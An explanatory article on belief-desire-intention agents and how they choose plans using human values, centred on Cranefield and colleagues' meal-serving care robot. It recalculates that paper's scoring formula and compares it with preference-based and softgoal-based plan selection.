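# How belief-desire-intention agents represent and learn human values

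## How a BDI agent chooses a plan, and what a value is

A belief-desire-intention agent (BDI agent) is a computer program that keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it has to bring about (its desires, or goals) and which courses of action it has committed to (its intentions). For each goal, it picks a plan, which is a recipe of actions and smaller goals, from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. Engineers have built such agents since the 1980s for tasks that include diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and sequencing aircraft at Sydney airport.

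In jobs like those, a programmer can settle once and for all what makes one plan better than another. This is harder when the machine looks after a person. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a much simplified care robot that must order and serve a meal for its user. The user may want pizza, need something healthier and have little money, and the robot still has to choose a meal. The user's values could decide that choice during plan selection, the step at which the agent picks one of the plans it could use for a goal.

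### From a theory of intention to a piece of software

The BDI model began in the philosophy of action. One common view there reduces an intention to desires and beliefs, so that intending to cook is roughly wanting a meal and believing that cooking will produce one. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*. His own theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Someone who intends to cook tonight may not have chosen a dish yet, but the intention already raises a problem to solve (what to cook, and with what) and rules out conflicting options, such as eating at a restaurant.

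An agent's existing plans can limit how much further reasoning it has to do, which helps when it has little time to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an architecture based on this idea.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) argues for the same three components on engineering grounds. Its example is an air traffic program, which may still be computing a landing sequence when the wind changes. The program needs beliefs because no single sensor reading shows the whole situation, and it needs a record of its objectives and their priorities. It also needs stored intentions so that it can keep to a choice until a change is large enough to matter. A program that followed decision theory would recompute the best choice after every change, which would use up the time it had to act. A conventional program would carry out its first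 choice whatever happened.

The designer decides how firmly the agent keeps to its chosen plan. Rao and Georgeff's "blindly committed" agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops its commitments accordingly, and an "open-minded" agent also does so when its desires change. If the care robot were single-minded, it would abandon the pizza when it learned that the pizzeria was shut. Only an open-minded robot would also abandon it because the user had changed her mind.

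The full logical theory was impractical to run because it required proofs that no procedure is certain to complete. Rao and Georgeff therefore built a simpler system that stores only simple facts about the present and ready-made plans for reaching goals. Airiau's lecture slides, *BDI programming*, class composing a plan from scratch as PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the computing time can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Rao (1996) then noted that working systems had kept beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures but no longer used the logic, and he defined a small language, AgentSpeak(L), with exact rules for how its programs run. Jason, an interpreter built on Java, runs an extended version of that language. "Belief" and "desire" are names for parts of a program here, and the design does not require a machine to be able to want anything.

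### One plan, and one turn of the cycle

A plan for the care robot might look like this in Jason's notation:

```
+!prepare(frozen_dinner)
   : in_freezer(frozen_dinner) & working(oven)
   <- take_out(frozen_dinner);
      !heat(frozen_dinner).
```

The top line is the triggering event. The exclamation mark denotes a goal and the plus sign its arrival, so the plan becomes relevant when the robot acquires the goal of preparing a frozen dinner. After the colon comes the context condition, which tests the robot's beliefs. The robot may use the plan only if it believes there is a dinner in the freezer and a working oven. The body follows the arrow. `take_out` is an action the robot performs, while `!heat` is a sub-goal, and the plan does not specify how the robot will achieve it.

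When the goal arrives, Jason adds the event to a queue and by default handles the oldest event first. It collects every plan whose triggering event matches. *Tutorial 3*, an introductory text on Jason, defines these as the relevant plans. Jason then checks their context conditions against the agent's current beliefs, and the plans that pass are the applicable ones. A selection function picks one applicable plan. Jason puts that plan on a stack, and the agent then has an intention.

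On each cycle, Jason takes one of the agent's intentions, in rotation, and carries out its next step. If the step is an action, the robot performs it. If it is a sub-goal such as `!heat`, Jason creates a new event and looks for a plan to handle it, using the agent's beliefs at that time. A robot that is making dinner can therefore still react when the user falls, because the fall adds an event to the queue and Jason can work on other intentions before dinner is finished.

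A plan can fail because, for example, the oven breaks or the freezer is empty. Some BDI platforms list all the applicable plans when they choose one, then try the others if it fails. This is quick, but the list may be out of date by then. Jason works differently, for reasons its designers explain in its FAQ. When a plan for the goal `!g` fails, Jason raises an event written `-!g`. The programmer can write a plan for that event that tries the goal again, rechecking every context condition. Without such a plan, the failure passes up to the larger goal that `!g` was part of. If no plan handles the failure at any level, Jason discards the whole intention and prints a warning, and the user gets no dinner.

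Another reason for caution about automatic retries, according to the FAQ, is that an interpreter cannot undo actions in the world. If a plan fails when dinner is half-thawed, for example, the recovery plan may have to deal with the half-thawed food before any of the original plans applies again.

### The meal as a tree

A programmer can lay out all of this in advance as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which is enough to achieve it, and each plan branches into sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in sequence.

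In Cranefield and colleagues' tree for the meal, the top goal is for the user to eat. Its single plan has three sub-goals: choose a meal, prepare it and consume it. The choices are pizza, a frozen meal and toast. The pizza can come from a local shop within walking distance or from a multinational, named "evil" in the paper, which is cheaper and less sustainable. Context conditions ensure that the preparation plans match the earlier choice. The frozen meal leads to plans labelled "defrost" and "cook". To fetch a pizza, the user can walk or drive, but the walking plan requires good weather and the choice of the local shop.

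The robot's single goal involves several smaller choices, and some of these affect things the user may care about, such as her health, her budget or the behaviour of large companies. The context conditions do not determine these choices. For example, on a dry evening with a full freezer, they allow nearly every branch.

### What the order of the file decides

AgentSpeak leaves it to the implementation how to pick among applicable plans. The official tutorial of Jason gives its default: the first plan whose context holds. "First" means first in the program file. Here are three plans for choosing a meal, each of which merely records the choice as a new belief:

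```
+!choose(meal) : have(bread)               <- +chosen(toast).
+!choose(meal) : in_freezer(frozen_dinner) <- +chosen(frozen_dinner).
+!choose(meal) : open(pizzeria)            <- +chosen(pizza).
```

This robot serves toast every night if there is bread in the house. Cranefield and colleagues describe toast as cheap and sustainable but highly unhealthy, because it lacks nutrition. If the top two lines of the program were swapped, the user would eat properly. The program never mentions health or money, but the order of its lines ranks money above health, and that ranking doesn't change on a birthday or after a week of toast.

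Programmers also have good technical reasons for relying on the order of plans. *Tutorial 3* describes an agent that sends birthday greetings. It has one plan for sisters, one for brothers, one for the rest of the immediate family, and a last plan with no condition, which runs when none of the others apply. This order only puts special cases before general ones. In the meal program, the order expresses a judgement about what is good for somebody, and a reader cannot tell the two uses apart by looking at the code.

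Leaving a plan out of the library can also be a hidden judgement. Rao and Georgeff mention that an aircraft could reach its landing slot in many ways, for example by flying low at full speed, but that the plans of their aircraft agents include only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. That may well be the right policy for an airport, but it is still a policy, and the agent cannot select an option that the programmer never wrote down. Léveillé (2025) notes in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* that writing plans by hand is tedious and error-prone, so some omissions will be accidental.

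A poor ordering of plans is easier to fix than a missing plan. By default, Jason selects the first applicable plan in the source code, but a programmer can replace the selection function by writing some Java. The new function could choose plans according to the user's values, but the agent would need a way to represent those values, and the standard BDI model has no built-in one.

### Value, goal, preference, norm

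*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a survey by Agiollo and Omicini (2025), describes desires as representing the agent's "goals, preferences, and values". Programs in BDI languages, however, commonly contain beliefs, goals and plans, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018). Anything the user cares about besides goals has to go into a plan's context condition or the order of the plans in the file.

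Suppose a robot is getting dinner for a user with high blood pressure. Making sure she has eaten by seven is a goal, which the robot can achieve and then drop. Her preference for pizza over the frozen dinner ranks two particular options. Her health is a value, a broad and lasting standard by which she compares outcomes in many situations, and which she never finishes achieving. Her doctor's rule against pizza on weekdays is a norm, which forbids an action, though the robot may be able to break it.

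Suppose the pizzeria closes early. The goal is unchanged, but one of the two options the preference ranked is gone, and the rule no longer excludes anything. The value still helps the agent choose because it distinguishes the frozen dinner from the toast.

A preference may or may not rest on a value. She may favour the local pizza because the multinational treats the environment badly, or because she likes the crust. Some researchers call the second kind of reason a valuing. The distinction matters when the robot has to guess her preference for a dish she has never ranked. If it knows she cares about the environment, it can infer something about whether she would favour the new dish and how she would like it delivered, but it can infer very little from her liking for one crust.

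Cranefield and colleagues want values to apply across situations in this way. In their example, a man who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday. The cake is a reasonable exception, but it would still be better for him to walk to the shop for it than to drive, so his health matters in the transport decision even though it was outweighed in the eating decision. A ranking of desserts could not guide his choice of transport. The researchers do not claim that people consult their values in every decision. Many decisions follow norms or long-term goals, and values influence these decisions indirectly, since people often choose those norms and goals with their values in mind.

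### Schwartz's circle and van de Poel's hierarchy

Cranefield and colleagues take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, people share a common system of basic values but differ in the priority they give to each, and a person's values stay relatively stable over a lifetime. If users differ mainly in priorities, a designer can write one plan library for all of them and change only the weights, instead of giving each robot its own vocabulary of values.

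Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to support each other and values on opposite sides conflict. Self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, concern for the wider world), and conservation (security, tradition, conformity) is opposite openness to change. Cranefield and colleagues illustrate the first opposition with an employer who pays low wages, which makes the employer richer and the employees poorer. A person can still pursue opposing values together. If wages climb too high, the company goes bankrupt and nobody gains, so the employer has to find a balance.

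Their own model is stricter than that, because it is designed so that two conflicting values cannot both be important at the same time. The circle partly supports this as a general tendency, but plenty of people care deeply about both their careers and their friends, and a robot would most need help balancing the two values for those users.

A circle of abstract values also doesn't specify what a robot should do in a kitchen. To connect values to actions, Cranefield and colleagues borrow from the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel, who proposed in 2013 that designers build a hierarchy with values at the top, norms beneath them and concrete design requirements at the bottom. Each item exists for the sake of the one above it. For example, the robot should leave out high-salt dishes (a requirement) to follow medical advice on diet (a norm), which serves the user's health (a value). Designers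 can use the hierarchy to work out what to build from the values at the top, and critics can use it to ask what a given feature is for.

The middle level of the meal robot's hierarchy is slightly different. At the top are self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Below them are what the paper calls concrete values: following the user's decision, her health, her wealth, and sustainability. At the bottom are goals such as serving the desired meal, a healthy one, a cheap one or a sustainable one. Norms are no longer a separate layer, which keeps the tree simple but leaves no obvious place for the doctor's rule about weekday pizza.

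Neither the circle nor the hierarchy gives quantities for particular actions. A questionnaire like Schwartz's may show that a user puts health above wealth, but not how much health a frozen dinner adds or how far a walk to the pizzeria makes up for the pizza. Van de Poel's chain connects the dish to the value without measuring the connection. The values themselves are also hard to measure directly. A programmer can use the user's money as a stand-in for her wealth, though her wealth may include much more than money. Yet a robot that has to trade a little health against a lot of enjoyment needs a figure for each, and in the meal tree Cranefield and colleagues supply those figures themselves, as annotations on the plans.

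## Scoring plans by their effects on values

Cranefield and colleagues annotate their meal tree with how much each plan raises or lowers the four concrete values: following the user's decision (labelled "desire"), her health, her wealth and sustainability. For example, choosing a pizza from either shop adds 20 to desire, and eating it subtracts 5 from health.

The effect of a whole dinner is the sum of the annotations along one route through the tree. The pizza from the "evil" multinational gains 20 for desire when the robot chooses it, loses 10 for wealth and 5 for sustainability when the robot gets it, and loses 5 for health when the user eats it. Its total is (20, -5, -10, -5), in the order desire, health, wealth, sustainability. The frozen meal totals (10, 10, -7, 15) and toast totals (5, -10, -1, 20).

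The evil pizza satisfies desire better than the frozen meal but is worse for health, so the robot needs a way to weigh ten points of one against fifteen points of the other. In this model, the weight of each value depends on how well off the user already is in that respect.

### States, targets and salience

For each value v, the agent stores a value state, S(v), which measures how well the value is currently satisfied, and a target, T(v), the level the agent tries to reach. Both use the same scale, so a user whose health is at 50 with a target of 100 is 50 points short. In the paper's example, someone who has gone without coffee for a long time has a low state for hedonism, which makes the need for coffee more urgent.

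A value's state decays when nothing has served the value for a while, which gives the agent more reason to attend to it. The researchers leave the rate of decay open but apply the same function to every concrete value. The root of the value tree is the robot's overall task of supporting its user. Values higher up the tree decay when all the values beneath them do. Targets stay constant for the life of the agent, which the researchers call a simplification for now.

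The last ingredient is salience, written sal(v, g), which is the weight that value v carries for goal g. Wealth might have a high salience when the robot chooses a meal and almost none when it chooses a radio station. The model takes these weights as given. It combines them with the shortfall to get the current importance of a value:

```
CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) - S(v))
```

The function f turns a shortfall into a degree of urgency. Designers can choose their own function, such as one that stays at zero until the shortfall passes a threshold. Cranefield and colleagues square the shortfall and ignore any surplus, so a value above its target has no importance, even if its salience is very high.

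The agent then looks for the course of action that leaves the smallest total importance:

```
minimise   Σ  sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) - S(v), 0})²
         v in V
```

V is the set of values. S(v) here has to mean the state after the dinner, because otherwise every dinner would get the same total. The lowest possible total is zero, reached when every value with any salience is at or above its target.

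### Turning the tree into constraints

A choice in one part of the tree limits the choices elsewhere, so the robot can't just take the best-looking plan at each branch. Choosing the local pizza looks good for desire, but the robot then has to get the pizza from the local shop, and that expense is annotated in a later branch. Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the whole tree into constraints, which are conditions that any valid answer must meet. They pass these to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for the valid answer with the lowest total.

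Each node of the tree becomes a variable that holds four numbers, one for each value. If a plan has an annotation, its numbers come from the annotation, and anything beneath the plan is ignored. Otherwise, its numbers are the sums of those of its sub-goals. Each goal also has a switch for every plan that could achieve it, and exactly one switch must be on. The goal takes its numbers from the plan whose switch is on, and that plan's context condition must hold.

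Other variables pass a choice made in one branch to the next. The paper codes the food as 1 for pizza, 2 for the frozen meal and 3 for toast, and codes the provider in a similar way. Selecting the frozen meal sets the food to 2 and the provider to "home", so the solver can no longer use a preparation plan whose context condition requires pizza.

The user can walk to the local shop only in good weather, so the translation makes one copy of the relevant subtree for each kind of weather. The model assumes that the agent knows the probability of each, and in the example good and bad weather are equally likely. In good weather the user walks, and the trip and the pizza together change her health by -1 and sustainability by 10. In bad weather she drives, and the changes are -5 and 7. Weighting each copy by its probability gives average changes of -3 and 8.5. Wealth falls by 20 either way, so the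 local pizza has an expected effect of (20, -3, -20, 8.5).

When the robot reaches that plan, it checks the actual weather and runs a second optimisation for the remaining steps. The method covers only checks at the start of a plan, so it would have to be extended for a robot that needs to find out halfway through a recipe whether the milk is sour.

### Making Jason follow the answer

A programmer asks for value-based reasoning about a goal G by writing `VBR(G)` in the agent's program. Before the program runs, a preprocessor replaces this with a call to the solver, followed by a step in which the agent pursues G with the solver's answer attached.

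The preprocessor also adds a test to every plan that could play a part in achieving G. The frozen-dinner plan from the earlier list of three would look roughly like this in the paper's notation:

```
+!choose(meal)[choice(C)]
   : (not .ground(C) | C[choose] = 2) & in_freezer(frozen_dinner)
   <- +chosen(frozen_dinner).
```

`C` holds the solver's answer. The new test passes if the solver selected this plan, which is number 2 for this goal, or if `C` has no value yet. The original context condition still applies, so the robot can't serve a dinner that isn't in the freezer, even if the solver selected this plan.

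If the oven breaks, the recovery plan has to pursue the goal again with an empty `C`, because the solver's answer would otherwise bind the robot to the choices that just failed. Unless the programmer calls the solver again at that point, Jason picks the first applicable plan in the file as usual, which here is the plan for toast.

This arrangement requires no changes to Jason, and the researchers expect it to work with other BDI languages. However, the agent cannot change its plans while it is running, because the preprocessor writes the constraints and extra tests beforehand.

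Cranefield and colleagues tested the method only on the meal tree. The problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and MOSEK, a commercial solver, took an average of 0.2324 seconds of solver time over ten runs on a 2.6 GHz processor. That is fast enough for choosing a meal, but the tree contains only four meals, which a few lines of arithmetic could compare. Ten independent choices with three options each would allow 59,049 combinations. A good solver need not check them one at a time, but the paper reports no timings for larger trees and lists scalability as future work.

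### The example, recalculated

In the main test, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. The user starts with desire at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. Cranefield and colleagues report that the best choice is the local pizza. Their own figures, put into their printed formula with each salience set to 1, give a different result:

| Dinner | Effect | State afterwards | Total |
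|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | (10, 10, -7, 15) | (120, 60, 73, 35) | 6,554 |
| Toast | (5, -10, -1, 20) | (115, 40, 79, 40) | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | (20, -3, -20, 8.5) | (130, 47, 60, 28.5) | 9,521.25 |
| "Evil" pizza | (20, -5, -10, -5) | (130, 45, 70, 15) | 11,150 |

After the frozen meal, health is 40 points short, wealth 27 and sustainability 65. The squares of these gaps are 1,600, 729 and 4,225, which add up to 6,554. After the local pizza, the gaps are 53, 40 and 71.5, and the squares add up to about 9,521. Since the agent looks for the lowest total, it should serve the frozen meal. The local pizza comes third, and its total is higher than the 9,300 before dinner.

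No choice of saliences would rank the local pizza above the frozen meal. The user's desire is already above its target, so the extra ten points from the pizza don't affect the score, and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. Replacing the square with another function wouldn't change the ranking, as long as the new function also grew with the gap and ignored a surplus. The mismatch is in the article's own arithmetic, and the article does not explain it.

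The paper reports three further cases. In one, all four values are equally important and the frozen meal wins. The formula gives the same result when, for instance, every value is 50 points short and all saliences are equal. The frozen meal then has the lowest score, 7,674, followed by toast at 9,126. In another case, wealth overrides everything else and toast wins, which makes sense because toast costs the least. Starting from the states in the main test, toast overtakes the frozen meal only when wealth has nearly five times the salience of the other values.

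In the remaining case, wealth is somewhat more important than the rest, sustainability does not matter, and the evil pizza is supposed to win through its "cost saving". This is harder to accept. The evil pizza does save money compared with the local pizza, but it lowers wealth by 10 points and the frozen meal lowers it by only 7, so giving more weight to wealth helps the frozen meal against the evil pizza. The evil pizza's only advantage over the frozen meal is ten more points of desire.

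The formula can rank the local pizza first for a different user. Suppose that after weeks of dull food her desire is down to 20, while her health and wealth are on target and sustainability is at 50. The local pizza then has the lowest score at 5,731, followed by the frozen meal at 6,174, toast at 6,626 and the evil pizza at 6,750. The robot has the same plans and annotations but serves a different dinner because this user's situation is different. The fixed order of plans in a Jason file could not achieve this.

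The main test also causes a problem for the value behind "desire", which is following the user's decision. On the evening in question that value stands at 110, which means the robot has already pleased the user enough. If she asks for pizza, her request has no influence on the result. A level with a target may suit enjoyment, which people can have enough of for a while, but it is a poor fit for a person's right to decide what she eats.

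### What the square does

Squaring the gaps makes the most neglected value count the most. When sustainability is 80 points short, a gain of ten points lowers the total by 1,500. When wealth is 20 points short, the same gain lowers it by 300. At the starting states of the main test, a very small gain in sustainability lowers the total about four times as much as an equal gain in wealth, although the two values have the same salience.

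This suits a user who wants a balanced life and has let one part of it slip, but it works badly if she neglects that part because she doesn't care about it. The robot can't determine from a low state alone whether the cause is bad luck or indifference. If it is indifference, the robot would work hardest to promote the value that matters least to her, and the designer could prevent this only by lowering that value's target or salience.

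To account for the weather, the model averages the effects of walking and driving before it squares the gaps. Squaring first would give the local pizza a total of 9,527.5 instead of 9,521.25, which makes no practical difference. The difference grows as the possible effects move further apart. For example, a dish might raise the user's health by 20 points on half of all evenings and make her ill, lowering it by 20 points, on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so with health at 50 the model gives it 2,500, the same as a dish with no effect on health. Averaging the squares gives 2,900, because squaring gives the bad evenings more weight than the good ones. The model's score therefore leaves out a risk that a carer would consider.

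### Buying one value with another

In a sum, a gain on one value can offset a loss on another. Suppose the same robot also controls the heating, and turning it off for the winter would raise sustainability from 20 to 100 and lower the user's health from 50 to 6. The total would fall from 9,300 to 9,236, so the robot would turn off the heating, even without counting the savings on fuel.

The cap at the target partly limits this kind of trade. Once sustainability reaches 100, further gains add nothing to the score, so with a salience of 1 it can offset at most 6,400 points of harm elsewhere. But this limit rises with the salience. If sustainability had a salience of 1.2 and the others stayed at 1, the robot would turn off the heating even if that took the user's health to zero. With a large enough salience and a large enough gap, a gain on one value can outweigh any loss on another.

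Designers have some ways to prevent this. The solver never selects a plan whose context condition fails, so a programmer could use such a condition to forbid turning off the heating in winter. Because the solver already works with constraints, it could also be given a minimum level for health. The published model has no such minimum, however, and the designer would have to foresee which values need one. Designers could also add norms that forbid an action whatever its score.

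A more thorough change would be to stop adding the values up. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, contrast a weighted comparison with a threshold test, under which an option is good as long as it keeps every value above a set level. Suppose the user's health must not fall below 45 after dinner and her wealth must not fall below 65. Toast fails on health and the local pizza fails on wealth. The frozen meal and the evil pizza both pass, and the test gives the robot no way to choose between them. If the minimum for wealth were 75, no dinner would pass. Mercuur and colleagues chose the weighted comparison for their simulated agents because it always produces a decision. That is useful when the alternative is no dinner, but the decision may still be a bad one.

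### Where the numbers come from

All of this depends on the annotations, and Cranefield and colleagues give no procedure for deriving them from, say, nutritional data or the user's own judgement. The figures are illustrative, and some look strange. For instance, driving to the local shop adds 7 points to sustainability, and walking there adds 10. Presumably most of that credit is for choosing the local shop, and driving takes away 3 points, but the single number doesn't separate the two effects.

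Another problem is that the right number for health depends on the user. A salty frozen meal may be harmless for one user and bad for another who has high blood pressure. Wealth is similar, since a trip that costs a poor household 20 points may cost a rich one almost nothing. So even if people differ mainly in their priorities, a designer could not serve every user by changing only the saliences.

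The values must also share a scale, since the formula adds points of health to points of wealth. In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) borrow the value state but record only whether an action raises it, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. They hold that how the state is represented doesn't matter. In one of their examples, a shopper who values frugality and quality buys a flimsy table for $100 when a sturdy one costs $200. The purchase raises frugality and lowers quality, so the two values conflict. If a sale halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it raises both.

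It is easier to agree on whether a plan raises or lowers a value than on how much, and for some purposes the direction is enough. But a robot choosing dinner within a user's budget also needs the sizes of the effects. Toast and the local pizza both raise desire and sustainability and lower health and wealth, so Chhogyal and colleagues' notation represents them identically, even though the pizza reduces the user's wealth by twenty times as much.

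When a robot scores plans by the size of their effects, the choice of units can change which meal it serves. Suppose the programmer measures wealth on a scale three times as fine, so that the target becomes 300, the starting state 240, and the cost of the frozen meal 21 instead of 7. In the main test, the frozen meal now scores 12,386 and toast 11,169, so the robot serves toast, even though nothing about the user or the food has changed. The programmer could undo this by dividing the salience of wealth by nine, but the salience would then be partly a conversion rate, and nobody could read it as a measure of how much the user cares about money.

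Errors in the annotations can also build up. The agent updates a value state by adding the effects of its plans and letting the result decay, and the paper doesn't describe any step that checks the state against the user's actual health or bank balance. If the frozen meal improves her health by 5 points instead of the annotated 10, each such dinner adds 5 points too many to the record, though decay removes some of the error. The robot could therefore continue to record her as well cared for while her health declined.

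### Values as needs that run down

The idea that a value becomes urgent as its level falls comes from simulations of social behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues take the combination of salience and shortfall from Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum, who had simulated smoking in public places using agents with both drives and values. Dignum was also a partner in SEMIRA, a European project on how smoking bans took hold in different countries. Its report, *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures*, describes a model of this kind called BanBar.

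The agents in BanBar have four drives: a need for nicotine, a tolerance for other people's smoke, a need to belong, and comfort. When a drive goes out of balance, the agent has a need to satisfy. Satisfying one drive can upset another, as when a smoker lights up and annoys his friends. The agent settles such conflicts by consulting its values, which include health and hedonism and are ranked by importance. SEMIRA compared two groups of agents, each with its own shared ranking of values, to represent different cultures.

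In BanBar, the drives run down and the values are used to choose between them. Cranefield and colleagues instead gave the values themselves levels and shortfalls. This makes the model simpler, but not all values behave like a craving for nicotine. A user who refuses on principle to buy from the multinational would not say that eating toast for a month made it acceptable to buy one of its pizzas. Under the formula, though, that month could push sustainability past its target, and the harm done by the pizza would then not count as long as the surplus covered it.

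The unspecified rate of decay also matters here. Suppose each value loses 5 points between dinners and the user starts as in the main test. Every dinner on the menu restores at least 5 points of desire, so desire never falls below its target. The frozen meal then beats both pizzas every night, so she never gets pizza again. With a faster decay, she eventually would. The paper gives no guidance on which rate is right, and the same function applies to her enjoyment, her health and her savings, which surely don't fade at the same speed.

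In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum present a later model that keeps the idea of needs without using the sum. They treat each value as a water tank that drains by 5 units at every step and fills up when the agent acts in line with the value. The priority of a value is its shortfall as a percentage of its importance. The agent considers only the actions that promote the highest-priority value, then chooses among them by its goals, norms and other motives.

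If the targets of the main test measure importance, sustainability would have a priority of 80, health 50, wealth 20 and desire -10. The robot would rule out the evil pizza, the only dinner that doesn't promote sustainability, and leave the other three to the next stage. This avoids adding health to wealth, and no gain in desire can outweigh a failure to promote sustainability. But the filter ignores an action's effects on every other value, so toast gets through even though it damages the user's health, the second most urgent value.

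Heidari and colleagues also represent Schwartz's circle numerically. The importance of two opposite values must add up to roughly 100, so an agent that gives 70 to universalism gives between 20 and 40 to power. Cranefield and colleagues similarly intend that conflicting values should not both be important at once, but their formula does not enforce this, so the designer has to choose annotations and saliences that follow the rule. The test case in which all four values are equally important fits this rule poorly unless their shared importance is low.

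Heidari and colleagues hold that in ordinary life values play an explicit role mainly in large decisions, such as moving house or changing jobs, and that goals and norms govern smaller day-to-day behaviour. Their simulated agents live in a fishing village, where they choose jobs and decide whether to donate money. Choosing tonight's dinner is a small, routine decision, so whatever the formula, a robot that recalculated a user's whole system of values every evening might be doing something that she does only when she decides to change her diet.

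### The case for scoring

Cranefield and colleagues answer part of this. Regardless of how people make everyday decisions, a care robot has to handle tasks with little in common, and someone has to supply the standard for each. Separate rules for meals, transport and medication could easily conflict, whereas one set of values can guide all these tasks, as in the birthday cake example. This is the strongest argument for the approach, and the errors in the worked example don't weaken it.

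They also argue that because people's values change little over a lifetime, the robot can rely on them while menus, prices and circumstances change. That may hold for the targets, which the model fixes, but the choice of dinner depends on the current importance of each value, which shifts with every meal.

The paper's third claimed advantage is that values make decisions easier to explain. A user who knows which values her robot protects can form a picture of it, predict its actions and come to trust it. Learning a separate rule for every situation would be much harder. But to predict tonight's dinner, she would also need to know the four states, the saliences and the rate of decay, none of which she sees. The paper does not include a mechanism for producing explanations and lists that as future work.

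Evidence that people decide by weighing values is limited. Mercuur and colleagues cite research in which values predict actions consistently but weakly, so even a perfect record of the user's values would leave much of her behaviour unexplained. They also observe that earlier researchers, including Cranefield and colleagues, had mostly built agents with values or norms without comparing them to human data. For their own comparison, they used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

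Their human data consisted of 5,950 demands and replies from earlier experiments. They simulated players who learned to maximise their own money, players who acted on values, players who followed norms, and a mixed group of the last two kinds. The mixed group's averages fell within the range of human behaviour more often than those of any other model, including the one based on values alone, though it missed some of the ways people's responses changed over repeated rounds.

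A care robot needs figures that reflect what its user cares about, though it doesn't have to decide as she would, and it would be a poor carer if it copied her worst habits. An experiment on dividing money provides little evidence about whether a particular set of annotations reflects what she cares about at dinner. In the paper's test, nobody ate a meal or gave an opinion on the choice.

Cranefield and colleagues leave scalability, explanation and decisions involving several agents to future work. A single robot cooking for a couple would face a version of the last problem, because it would have to reconcile two sets of states and saliences, and the formula takes only one.

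## Ranking plans by preferences, softgoals or values stated in words

Most people can say which of two dinners they prefer, but not how many points of health a frozen meal is worth. Some researchers have therefore designed agents that choose plans using other information, such as a user's stated preferences or a designer's judgement of when a plan is a good idea. Agents built on language models can start from a single sentence about what the user values. Unlike Cranefield and colleagues' robot, none of these agents keeps a running record of how well each value is satisfied.

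### Preferences attached to goals

*Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent whose users can say how they would like it to achieve a goal. For example, the user of a travel program may prefer a certain airline or kind of accommodation. The program follows the preference if it can and books the trip anyway if it can't. An earlier version, *Reasoning About Preferences in BDI Agent Systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and Harland, 2011), mentions a user who would rather take the train and spend the money saved on a better room. Recording that wish as a goal would be a mistake, because a trip without the better room would then count as a failure.

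A BDI agent often picks a plan before it has settled the details the user cares about. In the meal tree, the robot chooses the local pizza before it chooses whether the user will walk or drive to get it. Visser and colleagues handle this by having the designer annotate plans with their effects, which the system summarizes and passes up the goal-plan tree before the agent runs. The agent then chooses a plan by comparing these summaries with the user's preferences, written in a logical language called LPP.

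Suppose the user prefers dinners that nobody has to drive for. Neither the frozen meal nor toast needs a trip. The multinational's pizza always needs a drive, because the walking plan works only for the local shop. Getting the local pizza could involve walking or driving, so its summary has to include both. The frozen meal and toast therefore rank above the multinational's pizza, and a preference about transport has influenced what she eats. She would have to state another preference to rank the frozen meal against toast.

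### Softgoals with uncertain effects

A preference for a certain airline doesn't help an agent choose between hotels. Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, rank plans by broader aims, which they call softgoals. A plan satisfies a softgoal to some degree but never completes it. They point out that writers on decision-making call these aims values, and softgoals are close to values as defined earlier.

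In their example, a researcher called Bob needs money to attend a conference. He can apply to a national agency, ask his department or use his own project funds, and he wants to save time, work and money. For each plan, the designer lists its possible contributions to each softgoal, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with their probabilities. The department usually answers within a day, which contributes 1 to saving time with a probability of 0.9. When it is overloaded it may take three weeks, which contributes 0.6 with a probability of 0.1. The expected contribution is the average weighted by probability, here 0.96. In general, for a plan p and a softgoal s:

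```
EC(p, s) = Σ probability × contribution
PU(p)    = Σ Pref(s) × EC(p, s)
```

The first sum runs over the possible contributions of p to s, and the second over all the softgoals. Pref(s) is the weight the user gives to softgoal s, and the weights add up to 1. If Bob needs a quick answer, he might give 0.6 to time, 0.3 to money and 0.1 to work. The agent selects the plan with the highest utility, PU.

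This method can be applied to the meal by rescaling Cranefield and colleagues' annotations so that -20 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 1. With equal weights, the frozen meal scores 0.675, toast 0.59, the local pizza 0.53 and the multinational's pizza 0.50. The local pizza scores highest if the user's wish for pizza gets more than about 0.52 of the weight and the other three values share the rest equally. Her request therefore always counts, even if the robot has pleased her all week, but the robot would serve the same dinner every night until somebody changed the weights.

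Nunes and Luck tested their formula on a simulated commuter who could cycle, take a bus, drive a car or ride a motorcycle. The five softgoals were avoiding crashes, avoiding robbery, speed, low cost and comfort. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation drew random weights and events, with a crash probability of 0.3 on the motorcycle and 0.15 in the car.

| Way of choosing | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
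| Highest utility | 0.66 |
| Always the car | 0.64 |
| Always the bus | 0.63 |
| Random plan | 0.60 |
| Always the motorcycle | 0.58 |
| Always the bicycle | 0.57 |

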